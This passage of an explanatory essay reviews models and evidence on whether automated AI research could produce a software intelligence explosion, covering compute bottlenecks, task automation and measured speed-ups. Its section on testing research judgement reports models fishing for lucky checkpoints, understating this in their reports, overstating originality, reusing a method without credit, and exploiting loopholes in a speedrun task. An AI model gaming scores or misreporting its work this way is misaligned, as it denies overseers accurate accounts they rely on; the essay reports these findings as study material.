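Much of the evidence for such forecasts is opinion. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Forethought's later attempt to estimate the size of an explosion, objected that half the inputs to one of its main estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The reader worried that the formal presentation would make the guesses look like evidence. The same caution applies to the adjustments, of up to a factor of two, used to get from the historical data to an r of 1 to 4.

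Eth and Davidson also give a reason to expect short timelines and fast takeoff to go together. Because r falls as software approaches its limits, the earlier AI takes over research, the more likely r is to be above 1 at that point. An automated researcher that arrived in 2028 would have more easy improvements left to find than one that arrived in 2045, after people had spent 17 more years finding them.

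## Computing power for experiments

Automating its research gives a company more researchers but no more chips to test their ideas. Testing is hard to avoid because nobody can reliably predict from theory alone whether a new training method will help. A single test can occupy many chips for days. If a company has 100,000 chips for experiments and a million automated researchers, each researcher gets one chip for about two and a half hours a day. The researchers also run on chips, so adding more researchers can leave fewer chips for experiments.

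Experiments already use most of the computing power that goes into development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for the final training runs of its models. Automated researchers could make better use of this computing power. But even once they have made every experiment as efficient as possible, each improvement takes more experiments than the last, because new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then slow down.

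### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Road and rail freight are substitutes. Taxis and taxi drivers are complements, because a hundred drivers can do little more with one taxi than three can. Economists describe the whole range with a formula called the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

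F = [wK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − w)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

- F is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is labour. All three start at 1.
- w is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker.

Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the simpler Cobb–Douglas formula, F = K<sup>w</sup> × L<sup>1−w</sup>. When σ is 0, the scarcer input alone determines the pace.

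Suppose labour rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed, and the two have equal weight. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½, and research effort rises by a factor of (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)², or about 30. Under Cobb–Douglas it rises by a factor of √100, or 10. If labour and compute are strict complements, it doesn't rise at all.

| Relation between labour and compute | σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labour |
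|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy substitutes | 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |
| Cobb–Douglas | 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| Mild complements | 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| Stronger complements | 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Strict complements | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many researchers are added. The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight given to compute. Raising that weight from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling for mild complements from 32 to under 8.

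Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to the software feedback loop. If labour and compute are substitutes, the loop accelerates when r is above 1, as in the model without compute. Under Cobb–Douglas, it accelerates when r times the weight of labour is above 1. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two-thirds, so r would have to exceed 3, and none of their central estimates does. If labour and compute are complements, the loop can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a human staff of constant size would also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

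### One set of data, two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company's staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and how the companies responded should show how easily one can replace the other.

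The first version of the analysis measures compute by the number of operations. As compute got cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it that it took up a growing share of their research spending. Buyers behave this way when inputs are substitutes, and the analysis estimates σ at 2.58.

The second version counts how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. An experiment at that size then costs ten times as much. By this measure, the companies spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean strict complements.

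Both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company and year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Because the analysis already takes training compute into account, the second estimate then depends entirely on staff numbers. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the complements side, when they calculated compute prices differently. There is also reason to doubt the first version as a whole, because allowing for the size of training runs reversed its result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

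The data therefore don't establish whether limited compute would stop the loop, but they do show that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed.

### What small experiments can reveal

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines the experiments behind 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a model to check that the result was as good.

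The compute used for the other innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year. Training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Experiments have therefore grown more slowly than the models they inform, which suggests that the truth lies between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. Researchers may also have used more compute only because they had more. On the other hand, Barnett counted only the experiments in the original papers, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at full size.

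Barnett's count also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable innovations need scale. Josephson's team tested three techniques that help models of any size on a small version of GPT-2, and together they made training 3.5 times as efficient. The Transformer, which needs scale, makes training large models 10 to 50 times as efficient. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gains to innovations that need scale.

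In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how the gains change with scale. They started from an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, the innovations they tested made a modern model about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network the Transformer replaced. Including estimates from other research for better data and other improvements brought the total gain to less than 100-fold. They then extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023 and got a gain of 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. More than 10 of those doublings came from the two changes Ho had singled out, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data.

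These are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. A modest error in the slope would greatly change the total. The experiments also exclude methods developed after 2023 and any training after pretraining.

Small experiments can sometimes reveal a method whose gains need scale, although Josephson treats such methods as discoverable only at scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' small runs, the Transformer was already far ahead of the LSTM and its lead was growing, which someone with a handful of chips could have noticed. Josephson's own example, multi-query attention, was harder to recognize as useful in small experiments. It saves memory, but when it was introduced in 2019, researchers tested it on models too small to run short of memory, so its value became clear only later.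 A company that relies on small experiments will keep finding methods like the Transformer but miss methods like multi-query attention, and nobody knows how many of the remaining discoveries are of each kind.

### If the chips stop growing

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. A company facing such limits would miss the greater benefit its existing methods bring at larger scales, and would find it harder to recognise new methods that help only at those scales.

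Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a formula in which an AI's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either its algorithm quality or its training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. If automated researchers then improved the algorithms from 100 to a million, capability would stay at 10,000 until the company got more chips.

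They also offer a reason to think that a fixed stock of chips would limit progress less than this suggests. Companies may have found methods that suit ever larger training runs because they were planning such runs. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for methods that work well at the size they have, as university laboratories do now. That stock need not be small, since a company whose cluster stopped growing in 2028 could still test and use any method that works at 2028 scale. But the past decade provides little evidence of how many such methods there are, because hardly anyone at the frontier had to look for them.

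### Getting more from the same chips

Researchers can extrapolate from small runs, and Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size test, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant advantage like this speeds up research but doesn't change σ or the conditions for an explosion. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that it could learn as much from ever smaller tests.

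Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, citing two sets of scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting a model's performance from its size and training data. But the first set, from 2020, was misleading, partly because the runs behind it were so small. Companies that followed it would have made their models too large and trained them on too little data. Correcting the mistake took about two years, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction had made training 3.7 times as efficient by 2023.

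Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds an argument from history. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it hasn't. Josephson replies that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is a lot of computing power by the standards of a few years ago. The historical argument counts against the idea that experiments must keep pace with the largest models. It is weaker evidence about a feedback loop running on a fixed supply of chips, because the total computing power available for experiments rose throughout the decade.

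A second way around the bottleneck is that experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the loop accelerates if r is above 1. This would remove the bottleneck, but it assumes that experiments on models of a given ability stay informative as the best models improve. If researchers always need to test near the frontier, the gain cancels out, because better algorithms improve the largest models as much as the experimental ones. It also assumes that small experiments become more efficient too. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, very small training runs may have become only about 20 times as efficient in a decade, compared with thousands of times for large ones.

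AI could also waste fewer experiments, as Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 expect. Economists' estimates of σ describe the effect of hiring more workers rather than cleverer ones, so they may understate what a superhuman researcher could do with a fixed budget. The gain from choosing experiments better depends on how many are wasted now. If researchers learn something from only one experiment in ten, running only the useful ones would make research ten times as productive, and any further gain would have to come from better ideas to test.

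### Would compute bind early or late?

Sceptics at Epoch AI had pointed to US manufacturing, where one study put σ at 0.7. That would limit AI research to about five times its present pace and rule out even the multiplier of 25 that AI 2027 assigns to a Superhuman AI Researcher. Forethought gives several reasons not to apply such estimates to AI. The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automation would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods are closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise in days. The author, Tom Davidson, also thinks the implied limits are too low. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress by at most a factor of ten, and doubts that the limit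 is even as low as thirty.

Davidson therefore puts σ between 0.83 and 1, and concludes that compute probably wouldn't slow the loop much in its early stages, when AI labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software improves by five orders of magnitude within a year despite the bottleneck.

However, the early stages may end almost immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million automated researchers, which is already about 10,000 times a staff of a few thousand. With a σ of 0.83, that increase speeds up research 15 times, compared with 100 times under Cobb–Douglas. With the same σ, the speed-up is only 5 times if compute has a weight of two-thirds, as OpenAI's spending suggests. Davidson's belief that the ceiling must be high is also a judgement, based partly on talking to AI researchers, rather than a measurement.

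Even a bottleneck that binds from the first day allows a burst of progress. Suppose λ, the payoff from adding labour, and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, are both 1, and software quality now doubles every 4.5 months. With the 10,000-fold rise in labour, a σ of 0.83 and equal weights for compute and labour, software becomes 16 times as good in about five months, after which doublings take longer than they do today. With a weight of two-thirds for compute, it becomes 8 times as good in about eight months before slowing to today's pace, so neither case produces the runaway loop of AI 2027.

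### What companies could measure

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI that does research, and how these amounts change over time. The spending shares would show how much weight to give compute, which is now very uncertain. OpenAI's spending suggests a weight of two-thirds. But the AI safety researchers polled for AI 2027 thought they would keep 60% of their speed with a tenth of their compute, which implies a weight of only about 0.2 in a Cobb–Douglas model.

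To estimate σ, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would provide little information about σ. With equal weights, doubling only the researchers raises research effort by 46% if σ is 2, 41% if σ is 1 (Cobb–Douglas) and 38% if σ is 0.7, and no manager can guess that precisely. The differences become clear only when the ratio of compute to labour changes a lot. With a hundredth of its usual compute, a team would keep 30% of its pace if σ is 2, 10% if σ is 1 and 4% if σ is 0.7. Ho and Whitfill also proposed assigning compute budgets at random, and companies could now run such trials with teams of automated researchers, whose time costs less than that of human researchers.

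The companies' own records may already contain the most useful evidence. They show how each method the companies tried, including the failures, performed in small runs, and how some performed at full size. If runs a thousandth the size of the largest ones identify the best methods as reliably now as they did in 2020, experiments don't have to grow along with the largest models, and a shortage of compute is unlikely to stop the feedback loop early. If the smallest reliable test has grown as fast as the models themselves, Whitfill and Wu's second version is closer to the truth, and a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how far compute limits their progress, since outsiders have no other way to learn this.

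## Research judgement, unautomated tasks and waiting time

People could still slow research at a company that had enough chips for every useful experiment. If AI writes the code and runs the tests but people choose what to test, research can go no faster than people make those choices. Some work also takes time no matter who does it, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next.

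### The tasks left to people

Aschenbrenner accepted a limit of ten on the speed-up if AI did 90% of the work instantly. More generally, if AI does a share a of the work, s times as fast as people did it, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s).

When a is 0.9, research goes 5.3 times as fast if AI works 10 times as fast as people, 9.2 times if AI works 100 times as fast, and 9.9 times if AI works 1,000 times as fast. The tasks left to people used to take a tenth of research time, but in the last case they take 99% of it. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied why services that machines can't speed up, such as live music, become more expensive relative to everything else.

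The limit of ten assumes that a company keeps doing tasks in the same proportions. If coding took almost no effort, the company could instead run many more experiments for each decision its researchers make. In a model of many research fields, economist Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that the speed-up depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

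Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for the limit. If AI can do a share α of research tasks in unlimited quantity, and the whole human staff moves to the remaining tasks, research effort can rise at most by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>.

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution, but between research tasks. It is 0 if a company needs all tasks in fixed proportions.

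| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.3 | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 367 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 134,000 |

The limit of ten is therefore the strictest case. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value taken from a model of automation across the whole economy.

The limit also rises as AI learns new tasks. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks now and takes over half of the remainder every six months. Even if σ is 0, the limit doubles every six months, from 2 to 32 in two years. Research keeps speeding up even though some tasks always need people. But if AI never learned the last 5% of tasks, the limit would never rise above 20. The argument from bottlenecks is strongest if there are tasks AI never learns, and research judgement seems the most likely to be one of them.

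### A loop without full automation

Most models of the software feedback loop start once AI does all the research. Tadepalli asks whether the loop could sustain itself while people still do some of the research, and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do, and it includes improvements in the quality of that work.

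If an AI can't do a task, running more copies of it doesn't make up for that, unlike in the standard growth equation. Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

If L is the human staff and X is the number of human researchers whose work the AI could match, research effort is

R = [α<sup>1/σ</sup>X<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)<sup>1/σ</sup>L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

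The formula holds until AI can do so many tasks that people have to help with the automated ones. After that, R is L + X.

If a company's AI can do 90% of tasks and supplies 1,000 times as much labour as its staff, and σ is 0.61, research effort is 207 times what the staff could manage alone. Making the AI 1,000 times as efficient raises this only to 363, because progress is limited by the tasks people must still do. Raising the automated share to 99% instead brings it to 959. Further automation would then add very little, because effort can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI, which is 1,001 times that of the staff, so the company would need to make its AI more efficient to go further.

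A loop that accelerates indefinitely therefore has to meet two conditions:

- Efficiency must grow faster than research effort. The ratio of the two growth rates, r<sub>E</sub>, has to be above 1.
- The share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough. r<sub>C</sub>, the rate at which it shrinks divided by (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research effort, also has to be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading companies has become about 2.4 times as large. Comparing these as continuous growth rates gives an r<sub>E</sub> of 1.07, which is barely enough.

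Capability is harder to measure because nobody outside the companies has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli instead assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's tasks to calculate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli then credits software with 46% of the growth in time horizons and computing power with the rest, and gets an r<sub>C</sub> of 3.45, well above the threshold.

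Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for r<sub>E</sub> and 0.60 to 8.22 for r<sub>C</sub>. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, the loop met both conditions 49% of the time. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges simply span the published evidence.

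Whether r<sub>E</sub>, the value for efficiency, exceeds the threshold of 1, and by how much, depends on how Tadepalli combines four sources. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test. This is the closest measure of the quantity the model uses, and it would give an r<sub>E</sub> of 1.36 on its own. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency, one of which is close to zero because it leaves out every gain that depends on scale. Counting experiment compute as part of research effort would lower r<sub>E</sub> to 0.8. The result is too close to 1 to say whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

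The 60% capability estimate has weaker support than such a high figure suggests. It is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took people 18.5 hours, but the work left to people may consist of projects that take months. Starting the calculation from one-hour tasks would halve the estimate to 30%. Task length may also be the wrong measure of judgement. A senior researcher can reject a bad experiment in a minute, and an AI that completes day-long coding projects may still get that decision wrong.

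Tadepalli's model leaves out the shortage of compute for experiments, and that shortage would make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out research taste beyond the human level, except by counting it as extra efficiency on tasks AI can already do. AI 2027 relied on such taste for most of its acceleration.

### Loops through chips and money

AI could also design better chips, speed up other sciences and raise the income that pays for more computing power. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. The fields can accelerate together even if returns diminish too steeply for any one of them to accelerate alone. Growth becomes explosive if the combined technological and economic feedback outweighs the diminishing returns.

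The economists' column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that, in the simplest version of its model, automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough to produce explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much toward the explosive-growth threshold as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns have diminished much less in hardware. In one simulation, companies automate all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. When automation is close to the threshold, however, an explosion could take many decades.

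These figures assume there is no Baumol effect. The model uses the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which a millionfold increase in work on 13% of tasks raises output about sixfold, and further increases keep raising it. If the economy needed tasks in fixed proportions, automating 13% of them could never raise output by more than 15%, even after every worker had moved to the other 87%.

Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli finds a similar condition for AI research alone. Neither result establishes whether AI will automate the last tasks as quickly as the first.

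The wider loops make acceleration more likely, but not necessarily a takeoff within months. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Producing more chips is also the slowest of the three because it requires new factories.

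### Testing research judgement

Testing can partly answer whether research judgement will be hard to automate. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can take a project from an idea to a new training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

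Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published but neither model had seen. Models usually practise mathematics and coding by trying problems and receiving a single score for each attempt. The method, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), also lets a model learn from text that explains its failures, such as an error message.

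Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and after the same training time it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports overstated how original the methods were.

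Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among them by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments.

This is a hard standard, because the human method is a published success. Most researchers given 3,000 hours of chip time wouldn't invent anything as good, so the test doesn't show that AI is worse than a typical researcher. The test also covers only one invention. The misleading reports may matter more for the feedback loop, because they mean people have to check everything. If checking a result takes people a twentieth of the time they would have needed to produce it, research can go at most 20 times as fast.

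In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers, who graded the resulting papers, rejected both. The study was part of CRUX, a Princeton project whose agents had earlier built an app and got it into Apple's App Store. Kirgis and colleagues recorded their predictions before the agents started, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Two cases are very few, but the contrast between competent engineering and rejected papers fits Epoch AI's findings.

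Epoch AI also tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's benchmark index, met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make it risky to let them choose what to build on.

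### Where AI already chooses well

Other evidence is much more favourable to AI. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which models were better than experts, though only in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. They also cite agents that found better solutions to one AI safety problem than people did, and an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference.

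The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague instruction. It also cites Anthropic as saying that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its research with Claude. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) finds that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. These accounts can both be true, because a project contains hundreds of small choices and only a few that determine whether it was worth doing, so the share of decisions people make doesn't show how heavily progress depends on those decisions.

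AI does best when a research goal comes with a quick, clear score. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, researchers asked three models to shorten the time one chip needs to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 beat the existing record, though it also exploited loopholes in the task. Predicting which of two ideas will score higher is a similar problem, because past experiments provide questions with known answers.

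Deciding which questions are worth asking provides fewer such examples, which may explain why models can predict results well but do poorly on open-ended projects. An AI company could try to address this by training a model on records of its past experiments, including the failures, and testing the model's predictions on new ones. If that worked, much of research taste would be easier to automate than the tests above suggest. Larger choices, such as whether to abandon an approach, might remain difficult to automate because even a leading company has made too few of them to learn from.

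### Work that must happen in order

Even if AI replaced every person, some work would still depend on the results of earlier work. Suppose a discovery takes ten experiments in a row, and each one lasts a week and has two possible results, which determine the next experiment. Running them in order takes ten weeks. A company could finish in a week by running every experiment that might become necessary at the same time, but it would have to run 1,023 experiments instead of ten. With 20 steps, it would have to run more than a million.

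Trammell makes the same point with an extreme case. A company can't find the best possible model by testing every one. Even if each of a model's ten trillion adjustable numbers had only two possible values, storing every version would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. More chips let a company run more lines of experiments side by side, but the steps in each line must happen in order, so no line finishes sooner unless the chips get faster.

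Coordinating the AI workforce is another limit, and a company would have little time to get better at it. Chan and colleagues calculate that even at the present pace of efficiency gains, full automation would multiply a company's AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much, so people had far longer to learn how to organise them.

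Unlike human researchers, copies of an AI can share what they learn almost at once, and they won't leave to start competing companies. Trammell expects these advantages to allow a large but limited one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. But at present, copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Further training could eventually make AI researchers more varied than people.

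The limit may tighten as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI researchers would divide up the easily divided tasks first, leaving less work to share with each addition to the workforce. Measurements from human research teams, which are far smaller, could therefore overstate how useful a huge AI workforce would be.

Companies could test this now. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Keeping the period short would help separate the effect of duplicated work from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Researchers could then improve the tools that coordinate the agents and see whether larger groups became useful.

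### Retraining

The longest wait is usually for a new model to finish training, because a method that works only in a model trained from scratch cannot speed up automated research until then.

Forethought argues that retraining would slow an explosion without blocking it, because a company can use better methods to shorten its training runs as well as to improve its models. If researchers made training four times as efficient during a three-month run, the company could put the whole gain into a better model and wait another three months. Or it could use a factor of two to improve the model and the other factor of two to finish the next run in six weeks. If AI researchers became fast enough to find another fourfold gain during each shorter run, the runs would take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, and would total less than six months however many there were. Each new model would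 be less of an improvement than if the company had put the whole gain into it.

This can't continue indefinitely, since Ord's minimum time between rounds also applies to training. A model learns in steps, and each step starts from the result of the previous one. Methods that need fewer steps shorten the run, but extra chips help only up to a point. The company would also need time to test each new model before trusting it with research.

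A company could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model with further training, which takes much less time than starting again. Chan and colleagues consider this a possible way around long training runs but say nobody knows how far it can go. New generations of AI researchers could follow one another within weeks if most of the gains can come from further training. But if the important advances require new models, the first few generations after full automation would probably each take months, even with millions of AI researchers at work.

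## How much AI speeds up AI research today

In 2026, AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's code, employees said it made them about 12 times as fast, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures can all be right because they measure different things.

The share of code written by AI may be a poor measure of how much time AI saves. An AI that filled in only the lines a programmer could have typed without thinking would write most of the code but save hardly any time. Labour uplift covers a researcher's whole job, including reading, meetings and deciding what to try. The pace of progress rises by less than labour uplift, because working faster doesn't give researchers more chips.

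### Trials and surveys

In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took about 20% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of today's far better coding agents, but the trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

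METR began a larger trial later that year, but reported in February 2026 that the results had become unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part or held back some of their tasks because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial missed much of the work that AI helps with most. Among newly recruited programmers, it found a speed-up of only about 4%, which is the 1.04 that Kokotajlo used as a lower bound.

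METR (2026) then surveyed people about their own work. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. People may be using AI partly for tasks that weren't worth doing before, which would explain the gap. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR doubted that the increases were this large, and its own staff gave low estimates. METR's trial also measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025, when respondents reported a 1.3 times increase, though the two groups did different work.

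Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic also counted a missing answer as a "no".

Outside estimates for early 2026 were modest. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up for research engineers at 1.4x at the start of the year and about 1.6x by spring at OpenAI and Anthropic. In April, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them 4 times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it in exchange for every employee doing four hours of work each hour without getting tired. He thought it very unlikely that AI was worth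 that much. An engineer who writes code four times as fast but spends half the day on other things is much less than four times as productive overall.

### What eight times as much code implies

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), relayed from the same disclosure that Claude wrote less than 10% of the company's code before February 2025. It also relayed that, on a fixed test, Claude went from speeding up programs about 3-fold to about 52-fold in a year.

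Leading companies disclosed more in September. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) summed up these disclosures as AI increasingly building the next version of itself. The clearest public evidence about OpenAI is an example, GPT-5.6 Sol's work on the later stages of Luna's training, rather than a percentage.

Kwa (2026), who was lead author on METR's first paper on time horizons, calculated what eight times as much code implies for labour uplift. The calculation assumes that coding and other work each took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that the value of research is the square root of the product of code and other work. If researchers now produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, the value of their research has risen by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

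That formula rests on a guess about how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work, so Kwa varied σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, and found that it hardly affects the answer. The table shows three cases.

| σ between coding and other work | Coding speed-up that gives eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
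| 0.5 (complements) | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If extra code is of limited use, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for their output of code to rise eightfold. If code can replace other work, researchers code for most of the day, and a much smaller speed-up produces the same eightfold rise. The two effects nearly cancel out. A company could check which case applies by recording how its researchers spend their time.

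The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the middle estimate, 1.8, leaves an increase of about 4.4-fold and lowers the uplift to 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of the new code might be nearly worthless. The real increase would then be about 2.7-fold and the uplift 1.6. Much of the extra code may also go into products such as Anthropic's coding tool, which earn money but don't improve the next model.

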